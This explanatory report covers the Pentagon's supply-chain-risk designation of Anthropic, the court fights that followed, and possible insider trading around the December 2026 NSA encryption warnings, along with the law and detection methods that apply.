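In its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon wanted the company to hold back less and used a security label against it. The two sides agree on most of the facts, which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic gave the military looser terms than it gave ordinary customers, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon accepted these limits. It cleared the company for top-secret work after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million.

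That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" instead. The company dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. A senior Pentagon official said that military operations needed tools without built-in limits, and that using them legally was the military's responsibility. The Pentagon also had a serious practical worry. It said Anthropic had suggested in December that officials could call the company during an operation to ask for an exception, which no commander would want to do.

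Relations worsened in February. In *A Guide to the Pentagon's Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI*, Metz describes anger at a report that Anthropic had raised concerns about Claude's role in the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The company reportedly raised them with Palantir, the data company through which the military used the model. Amodei assured the Pentagon that he did not object to that use.

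On 24 February Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept the new term. Hegseth said he would otherwise designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February and offered to help the military change suppliers. The next day Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and told every federal agency to stop using its technology. Just over an hour later Hegseth accused it of "arrogance and betrayal", announced the designation, and forbade military contractors to do any business with it. Anthropic told the court that these measures could cost it several billion dollars in revenue in 2026.

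Hours after the deadline passed, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. OpenAI accepted any lawful use but negotiated technical safeguards, and three days later it added wording against the intentional surveillance of Americans. Critics said the Pentagon had given OpenAI what it had refused Anthropic. In a leaked message to his staff, Amodei wrote that officials disliked Anthropic partly because it had not supported Trump. He later apologised for the message's tone. Dean Ball, who had advised the Trump administration on AI, told Metz the Pentagon seemed to dislike Anthropic's "general political vibe" and to want to destroy its business.

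Altman had urged the Pentagon not to apply the label, and he had accepted the term that Amodei refused. His acceptance gave the Pentagon an ordinary commercial reason to prefer OpenAI, but that reason does not explain why the Pentagon did more than switch suppliers.

Gizmodo's *It Sure Seems Like Pete Hegseth Is Losing His War Against Anthropic* relays a report that Altman had been suggesting since the start of Trump's second term that the government take a stake in OpenAI. The proposal raises another worry about favouritism, because the government would then profit when its own officials restricted OpenAI's rivals.

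### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two procurement laws. The older one, section 3252, covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 is broader and covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. Challenges under the 2018 law must go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit, so on 9 March Anthropic sued both there and in the district court in San Francisco.

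| Date in 2026 | Court | Ruling | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 March | District court | Suspended Trump's ban, Hegseth's announcement and the section 3252 designation | Anthropic would probably win |
| 8 April | D.C. Circuit | Refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law | One company's financial loss mattered less than the military's choice of AI in wartime |
| 27 August | District court | Ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims | Officials had retaliated for speech, denied a fair hearing and misused section 3252 |
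| 25 September | D.C. Circuit, by 2 to 1 | Upheld the designation under the 2018 law | Anthropic's control over how Claude behaves met that law's definition |

In the August ruling, Judge Rita Lin held that section 3252 concerns covert sabotage, not open disagreement about a contract. The Pentagon had feared that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot access a model once the military has installed it, and that the Pentagon tests each new version before using it. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect, which left only its claim that it could not trust the company.

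The D.C. Circuit gave more weight to future versions of Claude. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas's opinion that the Pentagon could not rely on AI "trapped in amber". For each newer version, it would depend on Anthropic's training, which shapes what the model will refuse to do. Katsas accepted that the company's intentions were noble, but held that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". He had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower section 3252.

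Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson argued in dissent that the words around "manipulate", such as "sabotage", show that Congress meant deliberate deception, and that an honest restriction in a contract does not qualify. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to a different kind of threat. Every large developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so under the majority's reading officials could in principle exclude whichever ones they chose.

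The two courts also disagreed about motive. Both accepted that the Constitution protects Anthropic's public advocacy of AI safety. Lin found that officials had punished the company for its public criticism, whereas the D.C. Circuit found that they had excluded it for rejecting an essential contract term. The courts were judging different measures, which explains part of the disagreement. Lin was reviewing a government-wide ban and a boycott by contractors, and the D.C. Circuit only Claude's exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain.

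That exclusion remains in force. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as still open in mid-November. Morse thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

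### How judges look for a pretext

The leading modern case on pretext is *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019). Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross had added a citizenship question to the 2020 census, saying that the Justice Department needed the answers to enforce voting rights. Internal records showed that Ross had wanted the question since soon after taking office, and that his staff had looked for a department willing to request it. The Supreme Court held 5–4 that his explanation seemed "contrived" and sent the decision back to him. The administration then dropped the question.

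The Court rejected Ross's explanation because it had so little to do with how he had made the decision. It did not say what his real reason was, and it accepted that officials may have unstated reasons alongside the stated one and that the evidence before Ross could have justified adding the question. A developer challenging a restriction could therefore win without proving a hidden plan, but showing that officials also disliked the company would not be enough.

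To win a claim of retaliation for speech, a company must first show that the Constitution protects what it said, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government then has to prove that it would have done the same without the speech.

Judges are more cautious when officials cite national security. In *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), the Supreme Court upheld Trump's restrictions on travellers from several mostly Muslim countries, although he had called for a ban on all Muslims during his campaign. The majority asked only whether the policy could reasonably rest on something other than hostility to Muslims. They gave weight to the policy's neutral wording and to a worldwide review by several agencies. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote the main opinion in both cases, which suggests that the subject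 and the legal claim matter a good deal. Presidents have exceptionally wide power over who enters the country, wider than their power over what an American company may sell.

The D.C. Circuit showed similar deference in September. The majority left it to the president and the defence secretary to balance the risks, according to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026). Lin also accepted that she owed officials deference on security, but thought they had offered too little evidence to defer to. She distinguished another 2026 case, in which an appeals court upheld an executive order despite hostile remarks in the accompanying talking points. In Anthropic's case, the hostile language was in the orders themselves.

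### Five signs of pretext in the Pentagon dispute

Judges testing for pretext often look at timing, departures from normal procedure, unequal treatment, contradictory statements, and remedies that do not fit the stated reason, although no statute lists these signs. Each can have an innocent explanation, so judges consider them together.

Timing is suspicious when an official decides first and gathers the reasons afterwards. Hegseth announced the designation on Friday 27 February. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic, dated his four-page justification the following Monday, and the formal decision is dated Tuesday. Lin found no earlier record of any concern about supply-chain risk. The timing is much weaker evidence that the motive was to punish speech. Amodei's statement of 26 February was both a public criticism and a refusal of the contract term, and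 Hegseth had threatened the designation two days earlier. Lin replied that even the threat came only after the dispute had reached the newspapers.

The departures from procedure are harder to explain. *Anthropic Designated a "Supply Chain Risk"* (Mortlock, Mosman and Levine, 2026) pointed out within days that neither Trump's post nor Hegseth's cited any legal authority. Pentagon regulations require the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk, but Michael, who was responsible for research and engineering, wrote the assessment while still negotiating with the company. He said that a reorganisation had given his office the task. Hegseth also had to tell Congress which milder measures he had considered, but his letters described none. The Pentagon gave itself six months to remove Claude, which weakens any argument that an emergency justified such haste.

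The evidence of unequal treatment is mixed. The "supply-chain risk" label usually goes to companies suspected of ties to hostile governments, according to *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* (Croxton, 2026). Anthropic is American, and the government admitted that its technology was no riskier than its competitors'. But those competitors had accepted the Pentagon's condition, so officials were not treating identical companies differently.

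The Pentagon's contradictions weaken its case most. Hegseth had threatened to compel Anthropic to supply Claude, which makes sense only if the military needed it. On 2 March Michael called the company an "unacceptable national security threat", and two days later he wrote to Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. In a court declaration of 17 March he warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation. His next declaration, a week later, omitted this warning, and the government's lawyers eventually told the court that access to installed models was not the Pentagon's "true concern".

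Meanwhile, the NSA kept using Anthropic's models. In June, Gizmodo relayed a Financial Times report that the agency was using Mythos for offensive hacking and that about half a dozen Anthropic engineers were working there. People who feared sabotage by a supplier would be unlikely to want its engineers inside the NSA, though different parts of the Pentagon may have judged the risk differently, or the NSA may have thought Mythos too useful to give up.

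The remedy also fitted the stated reason badly. A fear of sabotage in weapons systems is no reason to stop the Federal Housing Finance Agency from using Claude, or to forbid a contractor to buy it for unrelated work. Read literally, Hegseth's announcement would have barred Amazon and Google, both military contractors, from dealing with Anthropic, in which they are major investors. The government later conceded that he had no legal authority for that ban. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, told Metz that the Pentagon should simply have cancelled the contract. But that would not have removed Claude from other contractors' military products, and the D.C. Circuit accepted that Hegseth could prefer a "clean break" to examining every contractor's use.

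The evidence of pretext is therefore strong for the boycott and the government-wide ban, but weaker for the exclusion from military systems. The Pentagon could have honestly objected to depending on Anthropic and also wanted to make an example of it.

### What secrecy keeps from a court

Lin had unusually good access to evidence about the dispute. The government publicly filed its whole official record, and Trump and Hegseth had announced their reasons on social media. But some of the best evidence of pretext was not in that record. Lin had Michael's "very close" email because he had sent it to Anthropic, which gave it to the court. She would probably never have seen it if he had written the same thing to a colleague instead.

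Courts reviewing an agency's decision normally rely on the documents the agency collected. They seldom order officials to hand over internal discussions without strong signs of bad faith, which a company may be unable to find until it has seen those discussions. If the evidence is classified, a judge may read it without showing it to the company, which then cannot point out mistakes. Michael's memo shows why that matters, since its main technical claim was wrong and Anthropic could refute it only after suing. The government can also ask a judge to exclude evidence as a state secret.

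The instructions to slow down are harder for courts to test than the designation was. Export-control orders like the one in June are exempt from the ordinary review that Ross's explanation failed, and an informal request may leave no official record. Usually only the developer knows enough to sue, and a developer that has agreed to cooperate has little reason to do so. A judge could examine the reasons for the NSA's reported request to pause cryptography research only if somebody sued.

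## How a security warning could be traded on, and what the law forbids

Bitcoin fell by as much as 14 per cent in the hours after the encryption warnings of 2 December, while shares in computer security companies jumped. Anyone who knew the warnings were coming could have profited from both movements, though nobody has published evidence that anyone did.

### Prices on 2 and 3 December

Bitcoin is a digital currency whose owners approve payments with elliptic-curve signatures, one of the older public-key methods. Someone who could forge those signatures could spend other people's coins. Nobody has publicly shown that they can do this, but bitcoin has no manager who could order a switch to newer signatures, so its owners had some reason to be nervous.

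Bitcoin's price was already weak before the NSA's announcement. The Korea Times' *Bitcoin tumbles nearly 14% as encryption alert dents sentiment* (2026) puts its record at more than $126,000, in October 2025. It dropped below $56,000 on 20 November 2026, when technology shares slumped, according to White's *Issue 112* (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *Unusual security alert sends crypto plunging* reports that it was under $60,000 on Wednesday 2 December, before the announcement, because investors feared a rise in interest rates and were taking money out of bitcoin funds. Crypto With Block's *Bitcoin Plunges on NSA Quantum Warning* (2026) puts those withdrawals at about $4.2 billion in ten days. Bitcoin closed that Wednesday at $58,868, according to Causa Markets' *Bitcoin −11.8% in bitcoin* (2026).

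*Cloudflare CEO Sparks Massive Crypto Sell-Off With Encryption Warning* (Torpey, 2026) dates the start of the fall to shortly after Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, posted about the discoveries on the night of the NSA's announcement. The announcement itself apparently did not set off an immediate collapse. Prince told his followers to assume that the discoveries affected any system using RSA or elliptic curves. "Yes, we were briefed on something. Yes, it's a big deal," he wrote, as quoted in MarketWatch's *Cybersecurity stocks jump and bitcoin slumps after Big Tech warns* (2026). He added that "we're not doomed".

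| Washington time | Price of one bitcoin | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Wednesday, 9:04pm | about $59,600 | The Jerusalem Post |
| Thursday, 1:34am | about $56,300 | The Jerusalem Post |
| Thursday, 1:39am | about $57,600 | The Jerusalem Post |
| Thursday, about 5am | below $53,000 | Crypto With Block |
| Thursday morning, at the lowest | about $50,900 | Torpey |
| Thursday, about noon | $54,265 | The Korea Times |
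| Thursday, 3:45pm | $51,912 | Causa Markets |

Borrowed money made the fall deeper. A trader who puts up $10,000 and borrows $90,000 to buy bitcoin loses the $10,000 if the price drops by 10 per cent. To protect the loan, the exchange sells the coins before the price falls that far. Those sales push the price down further, which can force the exchange to sell other traders' coins too. Within 24 hours, exchanges closed more than $2 billion of bets made with borrowed money, $1.9 billion of which were bets that prices would rise. The size of the fall is therefore a poor guide to how alarming the news was or how many people sold by choice.

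News reports mentioned other causes, including traders' expectation that the Federal Reserve would raise interest rates, perhaps by half a point. But Causa Markets notes that American shares and the ten-year interest rate hardly moved on Thursday, so rates do not explain a one-day fall of this size.

Starting at 11:27pm on Wednesday, around 50 bitcoins also moved out of each of six addresses that had been inactive for about 17 years. Together the coins were worth about $17.3 million, far too little to move the market by themselves, but the transfers may have made people fear that someone had broken the signatures. Nobody knows who moved the coins or whether the owners sold them. Old coins had also moved in September and November, without any sign that the signatures had been broken.

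Shares in security companies rose because investors expected them to sell more encryption. Palo Alto Networks gained 16 per cent on Thursday, and CrowdStrike and Cloudflare 15 per cent, according to *Michael Burry Said He'd Short Palo Alto* (Moadel, 2026). Burry, an investor known for predicting the American housing crash, had just said he would bet against Palo Alto. Shares in companies tied to bitcoin fell sharply. Strategy, the largest corporate holder of bitcoin, lost 13 per cent and the exchange Coinbase about 8 per cent, according to Hedgeweek's *Bitcoin plunges 14% as US security warning raises encryption fears*.

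### Three schemes

People who suspect foul play may mean that somebody traded on a true warning before it became public, timed a true warning for its effect on prices, or issued a false or inflated one.

The simplest way to profit from a warning is to trade before it is published. An agency analyst who learns that a warning will go out on Wednesday evening could sell bitcoin futures that afternoon and buy them back at a lower price on Thursday. These futures are contracts to deliver bitcoin later at a price fixed now. On ten bitcoin, selling at Wednesday's closing price and buying back at Thursday afternoon's, she would make nearly $70,000. She wouldn't need to influence the warning or understand the mathematics behind it, and a friend she told could make the same trade.

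An official who controls when a warning comes out could choose a night when few people are trading, so that the news moves prices further, or wait until a friend has placed a bet. The eight companies published their December statement late on Wednesday, after American share markets had closed. Companies often do this to give shareholders time to read the news, but bitcoin trades all night, so its owners had no such protection. An official could also time a warning for political effect, without anyone making money from it.

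Issuing a false warning requires control over its text. A trader who knows the warning is false could profit twice, first by betting that the price will fall and then by buying before it recovers. Inventing the December findings would have been very hard, because three federal offices and two competing AI companies would have had to take part or let themselves be fooled. Exaggerating a real finding would take fewer people. One senior official might be able to change "could eventually weaken" to "a significant threat", and few outsiders could detect the exaggeration while the findings stayed secret.

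| Scheme | What the trader must know | What somebody must control | Who profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading early on a true warning | That it is coming, and roughly when | Nothing | The insider, or anyone the insider tips |
| Timing a true warning | The chosen date | The date | The official or an associate; perhaps nobody, if the aim is political |
| Issuing a false or inflated warning | That it is coming and that it is wrong | The wording, and the experts who might object | As above, with a second profit if prices recover |

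### Who could have known early

The companies had been talking to the government since the summer, so a good many people probably knew something before 2 December.

| Group | What its members might have known | Rules on their trading |
|---|---|---|
| Staff of the NSA, other federal cyber offices and the White House | The findings, the wording and the date | Laws against using government information; senior officials must report share trades within 45 days |
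| Staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google | The findings, in some cases for months | Insider-trading law and company policies |
| Staff of the other companies that signed the joint statement | The statement, and at Cloudflare a briefing | The same; directors and top executives must report trades in their own company's shares within two business days |
| Contractors and outside advisers | Whatever their work required | Insider-trading law and confidentiality agreements; no general duty to publish trades |

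Outsiders know little about how the AI companies police trading in anything except their own shares. But Wired reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed an employee for using confidential information on prediction markets, where people bet on events.

Prince publicly confirmed that he had advance knowledge, and his company's shares rose. Neither fact is evidence that he traded on that knowledge. Any trade he made in Cloudflare shares would soon appear in a public filing, so he is far easier to check than a contractor who sold bitcoin from a private account.

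Some people may also have traded on gossip. Over the weekend of 28 November, Elon Musk wrote that a "few people" had told him an AI laboratory could break RSA-2048 (Tangermann (2026), *Anthropic Preparing Announcement About Its Encryption Discovery*). *Anthropic-Aktie im Aufwind* (2026), a German market report, described how a cryptic post by an Anthropic security engineer fed the speculation. On Monday, shares in Anthropic, which had gone public earlier that month, reached $107, up 36 per cent in five days (Tangermann (2026), *Anthropic Stock Spiking as Rumors Fly That It’s Discovered Something Earth-Shaking*).

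The papers Anthropic published that evening were less dramatic than investors had imagined. Tangermann (2026) noted in *Anthropic Just Released the Results That Had the Cybersecurity World Sweating Bullets* that the shares still kept their gain the next morning. A person who sold bitcoin on 1 December could therefore have acted on a false public rumour and made money when a different, true warning arrived. Statistical tests can identify unusual trades, but they cannot easily distinguish such a person from an insider.

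### What senior officials own

The best-known financial interests around the president would have lost money from a fall in bitcoin. He has a large stake, through a trust, in Trump Media, the company behind his social media site. Trump Media borrowed $450 million against its bitcoin on 30 November, two days before the warning, according to Crypto With Block's description of the company's filing. One of the two lenders can demand more collateral if the price drops too far, and the company intends to sell some of its remaining bitcoin to pay for its operations. Somebody who expected a crash and wanted to help Trump Media would have advised it to sell the coins rather than borrow against them.

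World Liberty Financial, a crypto business that the Trump family helped found, was already in trouble before the warning. Its digital token, USD1, which is meant to be worth exactly one dollar, fell to about 94 cents on 28 November and then recovered. Another crash would have made the business's problems worse.

Other members of the government have had similar interests. In his 2025 disclosure, Vice President Vance reported owning between $250,001 and $500,000 of bitcoin. Commerce Secretary Lutnick transferred his stake in the financial firm Cantor Fitzgerald, which lends against bitcoin, to trusts for his children. The government also keeps the bitcoin it has seized from criminals in a reserve Trump created in March 2025. Sacks estimated at the time that the government owned about 200,000 coins. If it still had that many, it lost about $1.4 billion on paper between Wednesday's close and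 Thursday afternoon.

It is less clear how financial interests in AI would influence a security warning. Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, has linked President Trump's role in Jensen Huang's return as head of Nvidia to Trump's trades in the company's shares and a $25 million gift towards the White House ballroom (YAC News' *Senators challenge Trump's Nvidia intervention over Huang* (2026)). That accusation concerns a different decision. Nvidia's shares slipped after the encryption warning, but the warning may not have contributed to the fall, because Huang was answering senators' questions about smuggled chips the same day.

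Buying shares in a security company would have been a more sensible way for an official to gain from the warning. Senior officials have 45 days to report trades in shares, bonds and futures, so they need not report a trade made on 2 December until 16 January. The rule apparently does not cover the sale of bitcoin itself, which an official might not have to disclose until the next annual report.

### The accusations

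The boldest accusation, that the US government was deliberately crashing bitcoin, is doubtful because the president's associates and the government itself stood to lose from a crash. The officials who issued the warning also published a reassurance alongside it, which they would have left out if they had wanted panic. The accusation's supporters can point to the vague and frightening announcement from a secretive agency, and to old coins that began moving the same night. One employee or contractor could still have made a private bet without his superiors' knowledge.

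John Deaton, a lawyer known for representing cryptocurrency holders, said traders who lost money on 2 and 3 December could have claims for damages only if the warnings were false and the speaker knew it or was reckless about whether they were true (EconoTimes, *Deaton Says Bitcoin, Futures and ETF Traders May Have Claims*, 2026). He was discussing Prince's posts in particular, but did not say that Prince or anyone else had broken the law. He acknowledged that a classified briefing might have limited what executives could disclose, and advised traders to keep records of when they read the posts and what they did next.

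Deaton's condition would be hard to meet on the public evidence. Prince said he had received a briefing, that the matter was serious and that there was still time to act. The later joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI is consistent with all three claims. His advice to assume that every RSA and elliptic-curve system was affected is easier to challenge, but he presented it as a precaution.

Experts disagree about how much the NSA's announcement revealed. The cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda read it as a sign that common elliptic-curve systems may be broken or much weaker than people thought. Adam Back, who runs the bitcoin company Blockstream, replied that the agency had already required a larger curve in 2022, and called the panic a failure of reading comprehension. If Back is right, investors misread a truthful document and are not owed damages for their mistake.

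Suing the government would be harder still. The law that lets people claim damages for federal employees' wrongdoing excludes claims based on misrepresentation or deceit. The main securities statute also exempts federal officials acting in the course of their duties. An official who faked a warning for private profit would have little basis for claiming this exemption, but the person suing would have to prove the motive.

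### What the law forbids

The law that applies depends partly on what the person trades.

Rule 10b-5 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock market regulator, forbids deception in connection with buying or selling a security. In *United States v. O'Hagan* (1997), the Supreme Court held that someone who secretly trades on confidential information, in breach of a duty to its source, deceives that source. The STOCK Act of 2012 confirms that federal officials and members of Congress owe such a duty to the government and the public. An NSA analyst who bought Cloudflare shares on the morning of 2 December because she knew of the warning would therefore break the rule. So would a friend who traded on her tip, if he knew that she had betrayed a confidence for a personal benefit, which can include making a gift to a friend or relative.

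The rule may also apply to an AI company's employee who trades in another company's shares. In 2024 a jury in San Francisco found Matthew Panuwat liable for insider trading. He had learned that his employer, a drug company, was about to be sold, and bought options on a similar company because he expected its shares to rise. His employer's policy forbade using its confidential information to trade other companies' securities, which helped the SEC show that he had breached a duty. An Anthropic researcher who bet against Coinbase before the warning could face a similar case.

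Bitcoin falls under the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which treats it as a commodity. It is not a security, although shares in a bitcoin fund are. Since 2010 the Commodity Exchange Act has forbidden federal employees and agents to use unpublished government information for personal gain in futures, options or swaps. Lawyers call this the "Eddie Murphy rule", after an actor in *Trading Places*, a comedy in which two brokers try to profit from a stolen crop report.

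The Eddie Murphy rule would cover the analyst who sold bitcoin futures, but not one who sold her own bitcoin. The CFTC's Rule 180.1, modelled on Rule 10b-5, fills some of that gap by covering ordinary sales of a commodity if the seller has deceived somebody or misused information in breach of a duty.

The law is weakest on the timing of a warning. A true warning deceives nobody, so an official who times it to move markets but never trades probably breaks no securities law. The date is material nonpublic information, however, so if he trades on it or tells a friend, the case becomes ordinary insider trading. Knowingly issuing a false warning to move prices is market manipulation, which both regulators' rules forbid.

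A separate criminal law forbids federal employees to work on particular matters in which they have a financial interest. It does not apply to the president or vice president, and it might not cover a warning addressed to the whole economy.

### The gap left by Blaszczak

*United States v. Blaszczak* has made it harder to prosecute people who trade on leaked government plans. David Blaszczak was a consultant who had worked for the federal agency that runs Medicare, the health insurance programme for older Americans. Prosecutors said he obtained the agency's unpublished plans to change its payments for certain treatments and passed them to a hedge fund, which bet against companies that would lose money from the changes.

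The prosecutors charged the defendants under both Rule 10b-5 and general fraud statutes that did not require proof that the leaker benefited personally. In 2018 the jury acquitted the defendants under Rule 10b-5 but convicted them under the general statutes. Those statutes protect "property" or a "thing of value". In December 2022 the federal appeals court in New York held that an agency's confidential regulatory plans were neither, and threw out the convictions.

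Despite the ruling, insider trading by officials is still illegal under Rule 10b-5, the STOCK Act and the Eddie Murphy rule. The ruling matters most when someone in the government leaks a plan and prosecutors cannot show what he got in return. It binds only federal courts in New York, Connecticut and Vermont, but many of the country's securities prosecutions take place there.

It is uncertain how the ruling would apply to the encryption affair, because some of the secrets came from a government agency and others from private companies. The NSA's decision about when to warn the public looks much like Medicare's plans, while Anthropic's and OpenAI's unpublished discoveries look more like business property. In *Carpenter v. United States* (1987), the Supreme Court held that a newspaper's confidential schedule for publishing a column was property, and upheld the conviction of a reporter who had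 leaked it to traders. A person might therefore face a fraud charge for leaking a company's findings, but not for leaking the date of the NSA's announcement.

The NSA leaker could also be charged with disclosing classified information about codes, and prosecutors would not have to prove that anybody traded on it.

### Cases over government information

Authorities have punished officials for trading on what they learned at work. Cheng Yi Liang, a chemist at the Food and Drug Administration, made more than $3 million by trading before the agency announced decisions on new drugs. He pleaded guilty in 2011 and received five years in prison.

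A closer parallel is the case of Jeffrey Royer, an FBI agent who looked up confidential investigations of companies and passed details to Anthony Elgindy, a trader. Elgindy bet against the companies' shares and then spread the bad news to drive the prices down. A jury convicted both men in 2005. Much of the information was true, so the case shows that a scheme built on genuine warnings can still be criminal.

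Newer cases involve prediction markets. In April 2026 federal prosecutors charged an Army soldier with using the site Polymarket to bet on the capture of Venezuela's president before it happened. The soldier had taken part in the capture, and prosecutors said he had won about $400,000.

In another case, reports in July 2026 said that Trump's longtime teleprompter operator had used advance knowledge of the president's speeches to trade on Kalshi, a prediction market where people can bet, for example, on which words a speaker will use. He settled with the CFTC, paying $173,539 and accepting a three-year trading ban, according to Basis Desk's *Warren, Merkley Press White House Over Kalshi Trading* (2026). The case shows that an aide with early access to official statements could find a market in which to trade on them.

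Two Democratic senators, Elizabeth Warren and Jeff Merkley, then asked the White House what it had done to prevent a repeat. In their release (Krakoff (2026), in *Warren, Merkley Press White House for Answers on Insider Trading Scandal*), they criticized an apparent lack of effective ethics safeguards. They also objected that Donald Trump Jr., the president's son, has advised prediction-market companies and has financial stakes in the business the CFTC regulates.

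### Weaker regulators

The CFTC, which would probably lead an inquiry into bitcoin trades, normally has five commissioners. White reported that in late November it had only one, the Republican Michael Selig, and that the SEC had two of its five. Garrett (2026), in *As crypto and prediction markets expand, their regulator shrinks*, found that the CFTC's staff and enforcement actions had dropped steeply during Trump's second term. The SEC has also brought far fewer cases. Kristin Johnson, a Democrat whom Trump nominated to the SEC on 12 November, called that decline "concerning". A single commissioner can still approve an investigation, as the Kalshi settlement shows, but a commissioner who owes his job to the president may hesitate to investigate the president's staff.

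Congress could have reduced the problem by banning officials from trading shares. Demands for a ban grew in April 2025, after Trump wrote that it was "a great time to buy" a few hours before he suspended most of his new tariffs and share prices soared. Moore (2025) reported in *Congressional Leaders Warning of ‘Insider Trading’ Could Have Banned Officials* that a ban was popular with voters and many ordinary members of Congress, but not with the leaders who decide which bills advance. Democrats won control of Congress in November 2026, and their incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate the Trump family's crypto businesses. From January, the chairs will also be able to subpoena trading records.

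## How early trading is detected

To find out whether insiders traded before the encryption warnings, an investigator first has to estimate what the market would have done anyway. Economists use a method called an event study, which has four steps:

1. Choose the moment when the news reached the market, and the period around it to examine.
2. Estimate how the asset normally behaves, using an earlier period that the news could not have affected.
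3. Subtract the normal return from the actual one. The remainder is the abnormal return.
4. Compare the abnormal return with the asset's ordinary daily variation, to see whether chance could easily have produced it.

The usual formula is

AR = R − (α + β × M).

AR is the abnormal return, R is the asset's actual return, and M is the return on a broad market index over the same period. β measures how much the asset normally moves with the index, and α is the asset's usual return when the index does not change. If β is 2, α is zero and the index rises by 1 per cent, the asset should rise by 2 per cent. If the asset rises by 5 per cent instead, its abnormal return is 3 per cent.

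### Bitcoin on 3 December

Bitcoin fell from $58,868 at Wednesday's close to $51,912 on Thursday afternoon, so R is −11.8 per cent. Causa Markets also reports that the Nasdaq, an index dominated by technology shares, rose from 24,689.01 to 24,753.69, so M is +0.26 per cent.

The other two numbers are assumptions. Suppose that bitcoin normally moves one and a half times as much as the Nasdaq (β = 1.5) and has no drift of its own (α = 0). Then

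AR = −11.8 − (0 + 1.5 × 0.26) = −12.2 per cent.

If we also assume that bitcoin's daily return typically varies by about 3 percentage points, the abnormal return was about four times the usual variation. Bitcoin has large jumps more often than a bell curve would predict, but chance is still a poor explanation for this one. The calculation treats Wednesday's close as the last price before the market reacted, and does not account for bitcoin trading overnight, when the Nasdaq is closed.

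The choice of a normal period matters here because bitcoin was already falling. *Bitcoin Just Crashed Below $54,000 as the NSA Raises Alarms* (Duprey, 2026) reports that on Thursday morning it was down 29.87 per cent over 30 days, including a fall of 8.63 per cent in the last 24 hours. Those figures imply that it had been losing about 0.9 per cent a day before the warning. An analyst who treated that decline as normal would set α at −0.9 and get an abnormal return of −11.3 per cent.

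The length of the window matters more. Measured from the same Wednesday close, the fall was 7.8 per cent by 10:36 on Thursday morning and more than 30 per cent by early Saturday, when bitcoin dropped below $41,000, as Inquisitr's *Bitcoin falls below $41,000 in steepest weekly drop since at least 2022* (2026) reported. A longer window includes the trades of investors who reacted slowly, but also price changes with other causes. Choosing a different end point can therefore make the warning look more or less damaging.

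None of these figures shows whether anyone traded early. A fall after the news measures how much the news surprised people who had not known about it, and would be large even if no insider had traded on it early. Heavy insider selling would tend to make the later fall smaller, because part of the drop would already have happened. If insider selling had lowered bitcoin from $60,000 to $57,000 before the announcement, and the price then fell to $52,000, the later fall would have been 9 per cent instead of 13.

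### Where investigators look before the news

An investigator can apply the same formula to the hours or days before an announcement. If the price was already moving in the direction the news would push it, that suggests somebody knew, but a small trade doesn't move the price noticeably. Selling ten bitcoin, for example, would not show up in a market where exchanges closed $2 billion of bets in a day. Investigators therefore also look at who was trading and how.

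Investigators can start with options, because these can multiply a small stake many times over. A put option pays off if a share's price falls, and a call option pays off if it rises. An unusually high number of puts relative to calls shows that people are betting on a fall. Investigators also look at short selling, which means borrowing shares and selling them in the hope of buying them back for less. A sudden rise in short selling just before bad news is worth investigating, though many short sellers are only protecting themselves against losses on other investments.

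On prediction markets, the telling signs are a new account, a single large bet on an unlikely outcome and a quick withdrawal after winning. Some of these sites record bets on a public blockchain, a ledger that anyone can read, so outsiders can follow an account without knowing its owner. Bitcoin's ledger shows every transfer between addresses, including transfers to an exchange's address, but not whether the owner then sold the coins, because exchanges record most sales on their own books.

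### How searching produces coincidences

Suppose an investigator calls a reading suspicious if chance would produce it only once in 1,000 tries. That standard is strict for one asset on one day, but it weakens as the investigator checks more assets or days. The table assumes that the readings are independent.

| What the investigator searches | Readings | False alarms to expect | Chance of at least one |
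|---|---|---|---|
| One asset on one day | 1 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 10 assets over 5 days | 50 | 0.05 | 5% |
| 50 assets over 20 days | 1,000 | 1 | 63% |
| The same, checking price, volume and options | 3,000 | 3 | 95% |

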